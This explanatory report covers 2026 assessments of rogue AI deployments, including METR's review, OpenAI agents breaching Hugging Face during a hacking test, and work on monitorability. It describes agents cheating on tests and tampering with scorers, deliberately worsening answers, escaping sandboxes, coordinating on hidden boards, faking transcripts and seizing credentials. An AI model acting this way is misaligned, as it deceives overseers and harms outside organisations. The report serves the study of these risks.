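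For example, an agent might use an engineer's account to start a second agent on the company's servers and leave it running without telling anyone. This would not be loss of control under the International AI Safety Report's definition, because the company could shut down the second agent after finding it. The harder a rogue deployment is to find and stop (METR's word is "robust"), the closer it comes to meeting that definition.

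### Why METR assessed whole companies

Earlier assessments mostly concerned particular models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for instance, covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic had listed nine ways in which sabotage by these models could set up a later catastrophe, including a "persistent rogue internal deployment". METR agreed that the risk was low, partly because Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes of autonomous work.

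An assessment like that starts to go out of date when staff begin using a stronger model, and an assessment done at release never covers a model the company does not release. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) adds that testing a model does not measure its opportunity to escape control, which depends on the company's security. Two companies could run the same model and face very different risks if only one let its agents start programs on its servers.

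METR therefore designed an assessment it could repeat at regular intervals, whatever the companies released in between. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes this approach as much more promising for misalignment risks than the usual check of a single model at its public release.

80,000 Hours also wrote that the transparency laws in California, New York and the EU cover models only once companies start selling them. That is wrong about California, whose law already covered internal use.

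### What the companies shared

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the technology was improving. A METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic with access to internal systems.

METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, but they had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments. In some of METR's earlier work, companies could review and approve what it published.

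The report sorts the evidence under the three headings that Delaney and colleagues recommend for companies' own reports: means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed, given the safeguards).

### Means

By early 2026, agents were doing a good deal of the engineering work at AI companies. METR found that they could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. In the MirrorCode benchmark, agents recreated some complex programs that would take a person weeks, without seeing the original code. According to 80,000 Hours, the best models completed almost all of METR's software tasks, including ones that take a professional 10 or 20 hours.

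The agents did much worse at tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of what an opponent would do. In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as it could. It made no money in any of its four attempts.

This difference explains most of METR's conclusion. The agents were good at ordinary engineering, such as starting a program on a server. But keeping the program hidden for weeks takes judgement, and an agent can't practise that by trial and error because the first error may expose it.

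### Motive

80,000 Hours quotes METR's finding that agents "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". Once testers had made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts. Another agent, told to speed up a program, tampered with the timer instead. A third found the answer key and then made its answer slightly worse, reasoning that a perfect score would look suspicious.

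Companies report lower rates, mainly because their tests include easier tasks. But OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29 per cent of samples, up from 7 per cent for the model before it.

METR also recorded 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The incidents included escapes from test environments, agents giving themselves extra privileges, made-up results and attempts to hide the evidence. METR drew these cases from companies' public documents, private reports and its own tests, and rated each for how far the agent had overstepped and how deceptive it had been. The total doesn't show how often agents do this, because nobody knows how many agent runs it came from or how many incidents went unnoticed.

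These agents were nearly always trying to finish a task, or to look as if they had. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. METR gave little weight to laboratory demonstrations of misalignment, so it based its finding about the agents' motives mostly on how they behaved on real or realistic tasks.

Whether cheating amounts to a motive for a rogue deployment is debatable. 80,000 Hours argues that it does, because agents often have limited computing power and could finish more tasks if they took extra. In one case, a task required Claude Opus 4.6 to use a particular older model, but the account had run out of credit. Opus searched online for a free model and used that instead, after identifying that the scoring would not reveal the switch.

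An agent with this motive has no obvious reason to keep going after the task ends, and its only reason to resist shutdown would be to finish the task. It could still do damage in the meantime, but the evidence supports a short, opportunistic rogue deployment much better than a long campaign against the company.

### Opportunity

An agent working for an employee often has that employee's permissions. 80,000 Hours reports that these can include permission to start jobs on the company's cloud computers, so an agent may not need to break into anything at first. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the weights of their best models more protection by requiring two people to approve access. Google planned a similar rule, and 80,000 Hours knew of no such rule at Meta.

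METR found that the companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality and had gaps. It was more confident about reading agents' chains of thought, because the best models still needed to reason in writing to do hard tasks.

### The conclusion

METR believed that internal agents "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments" but "did not have the means to make them highly robust". METR's Progress Report is more specific about what robustness would have required.

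| What agents might have done in February and March 2026 | METR's judgement |
|---|---|
| Start a minimal rogue deployment | Plausible |
| Hide one of significant scale from an active investigation by the company | Beyond their ability |
| Keep one running against a high-priority effort by the company to shut it down | Beyond their ability |

METR's conclusion is about what agents could have done, and METR gave no probability that any of them would do it. The 80,000 Hours summary left out the word "plausibly" and said that models now have the means, motive and opportunity. It also described the agents as pursuing independent goals, which goes further than the evidence on motive.

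Both negative judgements assume that the company reacts. To survive an investigation, an agent would have to keep its access, maintain backups and keep its own records, the cloud logs and the bills consistent with one another. An agent that got each of 20 such steps right 90 per cent of the time would complete all of them only about 12 per cent of the time. If the company did not investigate, far fewer of those steps would matter.

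METR, which later investigated the Hugging Face breach, expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

### Why a small rogue deployment could still matter

80,000 Hours reports that the researcher who worked inside Anthropic expected the company to catch a misaligned agent within days, or at most weeks, of it taking any meaningful action. Before then, the agent might plant a weakness in the company's code that made later sabotage easier. Staff would probably find and reverse most of what it had done, but they would have to know where to look, and any change they missed could remain after the agent was gone.

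A rogue agent might also do more harm inside an AI company than an equally capable agent could in an ordinary business, because AI companies own enormous amounts of computing power and build the next generation of models. The agent might be able to alter the training data of its successor, which would have a better chance of keeping any foothold it inherited.

The company could shut such an agent down, but it would have to notice it first.

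### What the pilot could not show

METR called its arrangements an excellent step forward but said they did not provide robust accountability. Any company could leave without explanation until it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not have announced the departure. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. A company with alarming results would have had the most reason to leave, so this rule could make the industry look safer than it is.

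Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR disclosed a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, a subjective judgement. Some details that supported its main claims were removed without a note. METR stated that, apart from the redactions it flagged, nothing important to its conclusions was missing.

METR depends on good relations with the four companies and disclosed how this affected its report. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, so the report does not show which one is safest.

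The assessment was also limited to AI agents intentionally causing harm within an AI company, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. This leaves out indirect ways of weakening human control, such as staff approving so much AI-written code that nobody understands the monitoring system any more.

It also leaves out honest misunderstandings. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes how an OpenAI user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include automatic security alerts and turned them off, so the people who relied on those alerts had less control than they thought.

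### A study of the organisation around the agents

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, June 2026) examines some of the indirect routes that METR left out. It defines loss of control inside a company as the point when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes AI makes to the company's code and systems in time to prevent serious harm. This definition is looser than the safety report's because it includes cases where people might regain control fairly easily after the harm.

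Carlucci and colleagues used three methods designed for complex systems, such as those in aviation and the nuclear industry, where accidents can happen even when no single part has failed. The first is used to find responsibilities missing from a company's plans. The second is used to find ways a sound safety measure could fail, such as being applied too late. The third is used to trace how small variations in daily work gradually weaken safeguards.

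They had no inside access, so they built a model of a typical AI company from public documents. They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The documents described access controls and monitoring in some detail, but named nobody to carry out four important tasks:

- maintaining the policy on what agents may access;
- assessing catastrophic risks and writing the quarterly summaries;
- pausing or restricting an AI system;
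- reporting incidents.

The documents named someone who could expand the use of an AI model before an audit, but nobody who could reduce it. Carlucci and colleagues accept that companies may well have such people without saying so. Other analysts might also have drawn a different analytical model from the same documents.

Carlucci and colleagues decided against estimating a probability. Researchers have no agreed way to break loss of control into measurable steps, no past catastrophes to count and no reliable tests of how models tend to behave. Anyone who tried to turn METR's "plausibly" into a percentage would face the same problems.

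### Developers' own risk reports

Anthropic publishes regular reports arguing that the risks from its models are acceptable. On misalignment, its August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the company's safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

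For misalignment that is already known or appears only in certain situations, Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from customers' use unlikely compared with harm from its own internal use. The company restricts access to its strongest models, but those restrictions don't address the risk from internal use, which it considers more likely. This judgement is about misaligned behaviour, so it doesn't mean that customers are less likely than staff to misuse a model.

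In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

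The terms of these reviews vary widely. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. The August report also contains a review by Claude, which can hardly be considered independent.

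### Anthropic's rating of Claude Mythos 5.2

In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic said it was less certain after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. In November, it also rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low for Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

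Part of the evidence came from more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs) that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Testers counted how often a model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. Two weeks later, Anthropic published Siren, a second evaluation of the same kind of behaviour, which Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) describes.

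| Model | First evaluation | Siren |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 12.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.6% to 1.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 0.6% to 1.6% |

Both evaluations show a large improvement. Neither predicts how often the models would break rules in ordinary work, because most scenarios in the first could be solved only by leaving the sandbox, and the models in Siren ran without the released products' safeguards. Stating the environment's rules reduced the attempts in Siren, which suggests that some of the misconduct came from unclear limits.

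In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk from misalignment was low, but disputed Anthropic's decision about its threshold for automated AI research. The main reason for caution about the low rating is Anthropic's own finding, reported by Help Net Security, that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

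### Models that suspect a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found the same thing when it tested Mythos 5.2 before release. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, December 2026) reports that in 96 per cent of runs, the model considered whether it was being evaluated. A model can consider this without believing it, and may behave no differently if it does believe it. But a laboratory that wanted to compare runs with and without this suspicion would get only about 40 without it from every 1,000.

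Infobae reports that in November, OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found that all six models they studied respected warnings less in a safety test than in similar situations during real programming work. The gap ranged from 10 to 37 percentage points. People usually worry about the opposite, that a model will behave well in a test and badly afterwards.

In 57 to 84 per cent of test runs, the models' reasoning described the run as a test, compared with 5 to 24 per cent of real runs. Their guess about the test's purpose mattered more. Models that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61 per cent of the time. Those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material treated the warnings as a trick and succeeded only 23 per cent of the time.

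The test and real cases were matched only approximately, and six models are a small sample. Even so, the result means that nobody can correct for models' suspicion that they are being tested simply by assuming that a model is somewhat worse than its test scores suggest. Records of real use become more valuable as tests become less reliable, but for internal models, only the company and the people it gives access can see those records.

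### Whether monitoring will keep working

METR was relatively confident in the spring partly because models had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks. That has become less true. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. For the best model AISI had tested before, the figure was about 6 minutes.

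AISI's technical paper *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. Google DeepMind also acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its predecessors, and OpenAI reported a significant drop in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra.

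AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or needs a lot of reasoning. A robust rogue deployment would probably need a lot of reasoning, so monitoring should remain better at catching a long campaign than a brief lapse. But AISI saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

### The planned repeat

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but had not published a second report on the four companies by December 5. The most similar report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers only Anthropic and examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

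The investigation took 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that Anthropic had made about two years' worth of progress, by earlier standards, in one year, and that most of the acceleration came from AI. The models responsible were internal and unreleased. Human researchers remained in control of the work, though METR saw signs that AI working fully autonomously would soon contribute more.

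METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but to avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to take more on trust than METR did. Two weeks later, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. METR's judgement that agents could not sustain a rogue deployment relied on weaknesses it observed in February and March, and it has not published a retest covering all four companies.

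## The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, two months after METR forecast that rogue deployments would soon become more robust, agents inside OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents used an unapproved message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The models' weights stayed private.

### A test with the safeguards off

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each received software with a known weakness and had to build a working attack from it, then retrieve a hidden code, or "flag", as proof. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it ran the test without the filters that block dangerous requests in its products. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) added that the models refused fewer hacking requests than usual.

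OpenAI's technical report, published in August, identifies two models involved in the breach. One, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale, though customers used a version with more safeguards. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model of similar size that only a few employees used. OpenAI had trained it to persist at long tasks and to work with other agents. The company first called it a pre-release model, then said a week later that it had never planned to release the model.

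Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox with no direct internet access. But the agents could all install software from the same store on OpenAI's network.

Many of the 898 tasks may have been impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of them, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A model trained not to give up kept looking for other ways to pass. OpenAI found that the longer it let agents reason, the more likely they were to join the board.

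### Warnings from May to July

The behaviour began in training, two months before the attack. On May 12 an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the software store, asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and added their own. By May 26 agents were using the store to reach the internet.

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble several times before they understood them.

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
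|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | OpenAI's report describes no response |
| June 27 | Agents scanning the internal network during an ExploitGym run and using a message board | On-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run |
| July 5 | The store had crashed, and agents had administrator control of it | Took the store offline, rebuilt it with tighter limits and resumed testing on July 7 |
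| July 17 | Hugging Face had announced a breach the day before | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | Unusual activity by accounts linked to the store | Began stopping the runs five and a half hours after the alert |

OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. The June 27 alert is the most troubling because responders had correctly traced the activity to ExploitGym, knew about the message board and could have ended the run, but let it continue.

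### How the attack grew

The rebuilt store kept agents off the internet for less than two days. On July 8 they found another way to reach it and set up a new message board. The research model had been in training while the earlier board existed, and OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for communicating through improvised channels.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the next few days for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had access to more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including the agents’ chains of thought. In a summary of the same title, Greenblatt (2026) estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity.

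OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Within hours of the first message, more than 50 were using the board, and they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They could have passed by submitting these flags, but they had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way. They spent days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not have.

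One agent did much of the organising and sent out hundreds of assignments. Some agents tried to replace the software they had to attack with an easier version. Others worked on faking their own records or tampering with the scorer. The agents targeted Hugging Face because they hoped to find other ExploitGym runs there, which might show how the scorer worked. OpenAI initially thought the agents wanted the answers themselves. Wijk and colleagues found that learning about the scorer seemed to matter more, since many agents were already sure their tasks had no legitimate solution.

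On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that people had exposed online, and it posted them on the board. The next day an agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose private information, and hundreds of other agents stopped what they were doing to join in. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

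According to OpenAI, the agents reached systems belonging to several organisations:

- At Hugging Face, they ran commands on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, read some private data and obtained credentials for the company's internal network and messaging service.
- They used four accounts on four other online services, one of them to relay traffic and another to store data. They also broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud provider.
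- At OpenAI itself, they gained administrator control of part of the research infrastructure on July 19 and read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets.

The agents on July 19 included some running a different unreleased model. They found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of the software store, so the earlier agents' work still had effects after their runs had ended.

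### How it stopped

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with an AI-assisted monitoring system and cut off access on July 13. The attack was already subsiding by then. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents' runs had ended at the same time, and by that morning all the main coordinators the investigators identified had stopped too. Wijk and colleagues do not know why. OpenAI can't have deliberately stopped them in response to the attack, because it did not yet know about the attack.

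Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI linked the breach to its own agents on July 20, when its responders found credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but they found another version still in use and shut it down on July 29.

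OpenAI then restricted access to the weights, which it could do only because nobody outside the company had a copy. It had needed nine days from the first intrusion into Hugging Face to discover that it had weights to withdraw, and another nine to find the last version.

### Which kinds of access contributed

Several access conditions were at work together, and most of them concern what the model could reach.

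| Condition | What it meant here | How it affected the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use before release | Only a few employees used the main model | Outsiders could not recognise it, so Hugging Face did not know what was attacking it |
| Relaxed safeguards | No product filters, product safety instructions or automatic review of risky actions | Removed checks that might have stopped agents early |
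| Tools | Agents could run code, install software and use shared credentials | Gave them the means to probe their surroundings |
| Many agents together | About 1,200 agents in contact, although they should have been separate | Let them share discoveries and divide the work |
| An unintended route to the internet | Flaws in the software store | Allowed a problem inside OpenAI to reach other companies |
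| Closed weights | Both models stayed private | Did not prevent the breach, but let OpenAI withdraw the main model |

After the incident, OpenAI measured the effect of the relaxed safeguards by running ExploitGym with the software and instructions from its coding product. This could reduce the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test to less than 1 per cent of its earlier level. The result is preliminary, and OpenAI doesn't say which model it tested. It was probably not the research model, because OpenAI's own researchers could no longer use that model by the time of the METR investigation. The result still suggests that the same model can behave very differently depending on the system around it, as Apollo Research's framework would predict.

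### The UN panel's findings

On September 21 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief on the breach. Its main finding is that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together in a real system outside the laboratory.

In the passages that Common Dreams quoted, the agents' goal was to cheat on the evaluation and hide the evidence, a goal no developer had assigned. Getting out of the sandbox and onto the internet were steps towards that goal.

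The panel gives two explanations for the breach, weak security and current training methods, and considers the second more serious. OpenAI had overlooked basic security practices, and safeguards were not improving as fast as the models. Current training methods can also lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. A company can repair a badly isolated network, but it is less clear what it can do if agents come to understand its safeguards and plan around them.

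OpenAI's review supports the concern about training. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time, but the website offered no way to set it. The agent gave itself full control of the computer and used that control to change the time, and the training process rewarded it. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

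The brief also describes the agents' conduct as malicious. According to ABC Color's *El jaqueo de OpenAI a Hugging Face refleja pérdida de control* (2026), the panel described it this way because the agents identified actions as unauthorised in their written reasoning, then carried them out and tried to hide them.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not predict severe loss of control or estimate its probability or timing, but it also does not treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. It reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, and warns that they may not be enough for more capable agents, but it makes no recommendations. It adds that failures can cross borders and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern.

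### The objection that nobody lost control

Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who works on the safety of AI systems, rejected the idea that the agents had escaped control. OpenAI had given them a task and the means to do it, and they did it. On this view, the breach was the company's failure, and talk of runaway agents distracts from the people who set up the test.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) similarly argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel presents a failure of corporate oversight as mainly a failure of alignment, and so neglects established ways of holding companies liable. Security specialists at the SANS Internet Storm Center concluded in *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* that the attack's speed and autonomy were new but its techniques were familiar.

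Much of the record supports Khlaaf. OpenAI told the agents to hack, turned off the safeguards, set tasks that may have had no solution and gave every agent the same credentials for the store. Its staff also decided in June not to stop a run in which agents were already misbehaving. Better human decisions could have prevented the breach without any change to the models.

The agents' assigned task was to attack one piece of software inside a sandbox, and their reasoning shows they knew that Hugging Face was not part of it. Wijk and colleagues found that agents realised the attack on Hugging Face was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part. At least one agent refused after identifying the activity as malicious, so the set-up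 did not force every agent to join.

When agents had little computing budget left, "recruiters" persuaded them to run experiments that would probably make them fail but would give the others useful information. An agent only carrying out its assigned task would have had no reason to agree.

The panel's word "malicious" also overstates the evidence. The agents clearly knew they were breaking rules, but there is little sign that they wanted to cause harm. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Most of the deception targeted an automated scorer. Greenblatt reports that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and they wrote openly about cheating in their chains of thought.

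The agents' attempts to hide evidence still matter for control. At least 20 per cent of the agents studied showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked actions, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The fakes the investigators saw were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could have missed better ones. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with the faked entries in the transcripts it gave the investigators, unless the transcripts and those logs are separate records.

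Khlaaf is right that people could still end the runs. But if the objection means that the agents only did what OpenAI had asked, it is wrong, because the agents knowingly went beyond their task, as the panel says. The panel's phrase "goals of their own" fits less well, because the agents were still trying to get a passing score, and training had rewarded cheating as a way to get one. Nobody at OpenAI tried to stop the agents during the attack, so we don't know whether they would have resisted being shut down.

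The investigation was also limited. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they examined and could remove non-public information from their report. They could not run the research model, and they relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, mostly using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the account of the training runs comes from OpenAI alone.

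### Why Hugging Face used an open model

Hugging Face's responders had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions. They first tried using leading closed models through commercial APIs, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The logs contained many real attack commands, and the providers blocked the requests because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker.

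The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. AI agents reconstructed the attack in hours, a task that usually takes days. Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

The open model helped people find out which credentials the agents had touched and what damage they had done, which responders need to know to regain control of a system. This is a clear counterexample to the claim that openness only adds risk, but it does not show that open weights reduce risk overall, because attackers can also run an open model without a provider's safeguards. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

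Closed providers could solve part of the problem by giving trusted defenders fewer restrictions, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a programme after the breach. But a defender would have to join before an attack and would still have to send sensitive logs to another company.

The breach also shows an advantage of closed models. Hugging Face could not tell at first whether its attacker was using a manipulated hosted model or an unrestricted open one. OpenAI could eventually answer that because the agents had run on its computers and left records there. If someone had run the same agents on downloaded weights, the developer might have had no records to check.

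### Anthropic's four incidents

Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

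| | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Route to the internet | Found and exploited flaws in a restricted system | Already open by mistake |
| What they understood | Recognised that the attack was out of scope | Had been told it was a simulation, and discounted evidence that it was real |
| Concealment | Tried to fool an automated scorer | None found in these four cases |

Khlaaf's objection fits Anthropic's cases better, because the models were doing assigned tasks with access that people had given them by accident. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly. UK government testers reported a separate incident, which is not among these four cases.

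OpenAI's breach was unusual in its scale and coordination, but CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during hacking tests.

### Pauses and a 35-second halt

OpenAI's August report listed many changes. The company removed the shared software store from the research environment, required stronger sandboxes for high-risk work and put two separate layers of network controls around those sandboxes. It also extended chain-of-thought monitoring to the training and testing of its frontier models. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

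OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But staff also received an alert on June 27 and decided to do nothing. The rule about pausing deals with that mistake more directly than an earlier alert would.

On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). The company began a broader pause on September 20, stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 because a research model had gained limited internet access. This second pause came a month after the containment plan was published, so the changes were either unfinished or too weak.

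OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company's safeguards since the breach. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access and uses its strongest models to continually test the containment. It now writes safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough, and reviews each model before staff can use it and again before release. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

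A halt that fast would have made a difference on July 19, when agents were reading stored secrets between the first alert and the first attempts to stop them, but not between July 8 and July 13, because nobody knew there was anything to halt. Stopping a model's output also doesn't remove any accounts, keys or programs its agents have created, as the reuse of old keys on July 19 showed.

### California's lawsuit

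California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). The warnings from May onwards support the state's argument, especially the administrator-level compromise staff found three days before agents reached the internet again. OpenAI can reply that the agents used previously unknown flaws in another company's software, and that OpenAI had repaired and restricted the store before testing resumed.

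A court could decide what OpenAI should have foreseen and done without deciding whether the agents were misaligned. That would bring the case close to the corporate liability that Tucker and colleagues want.
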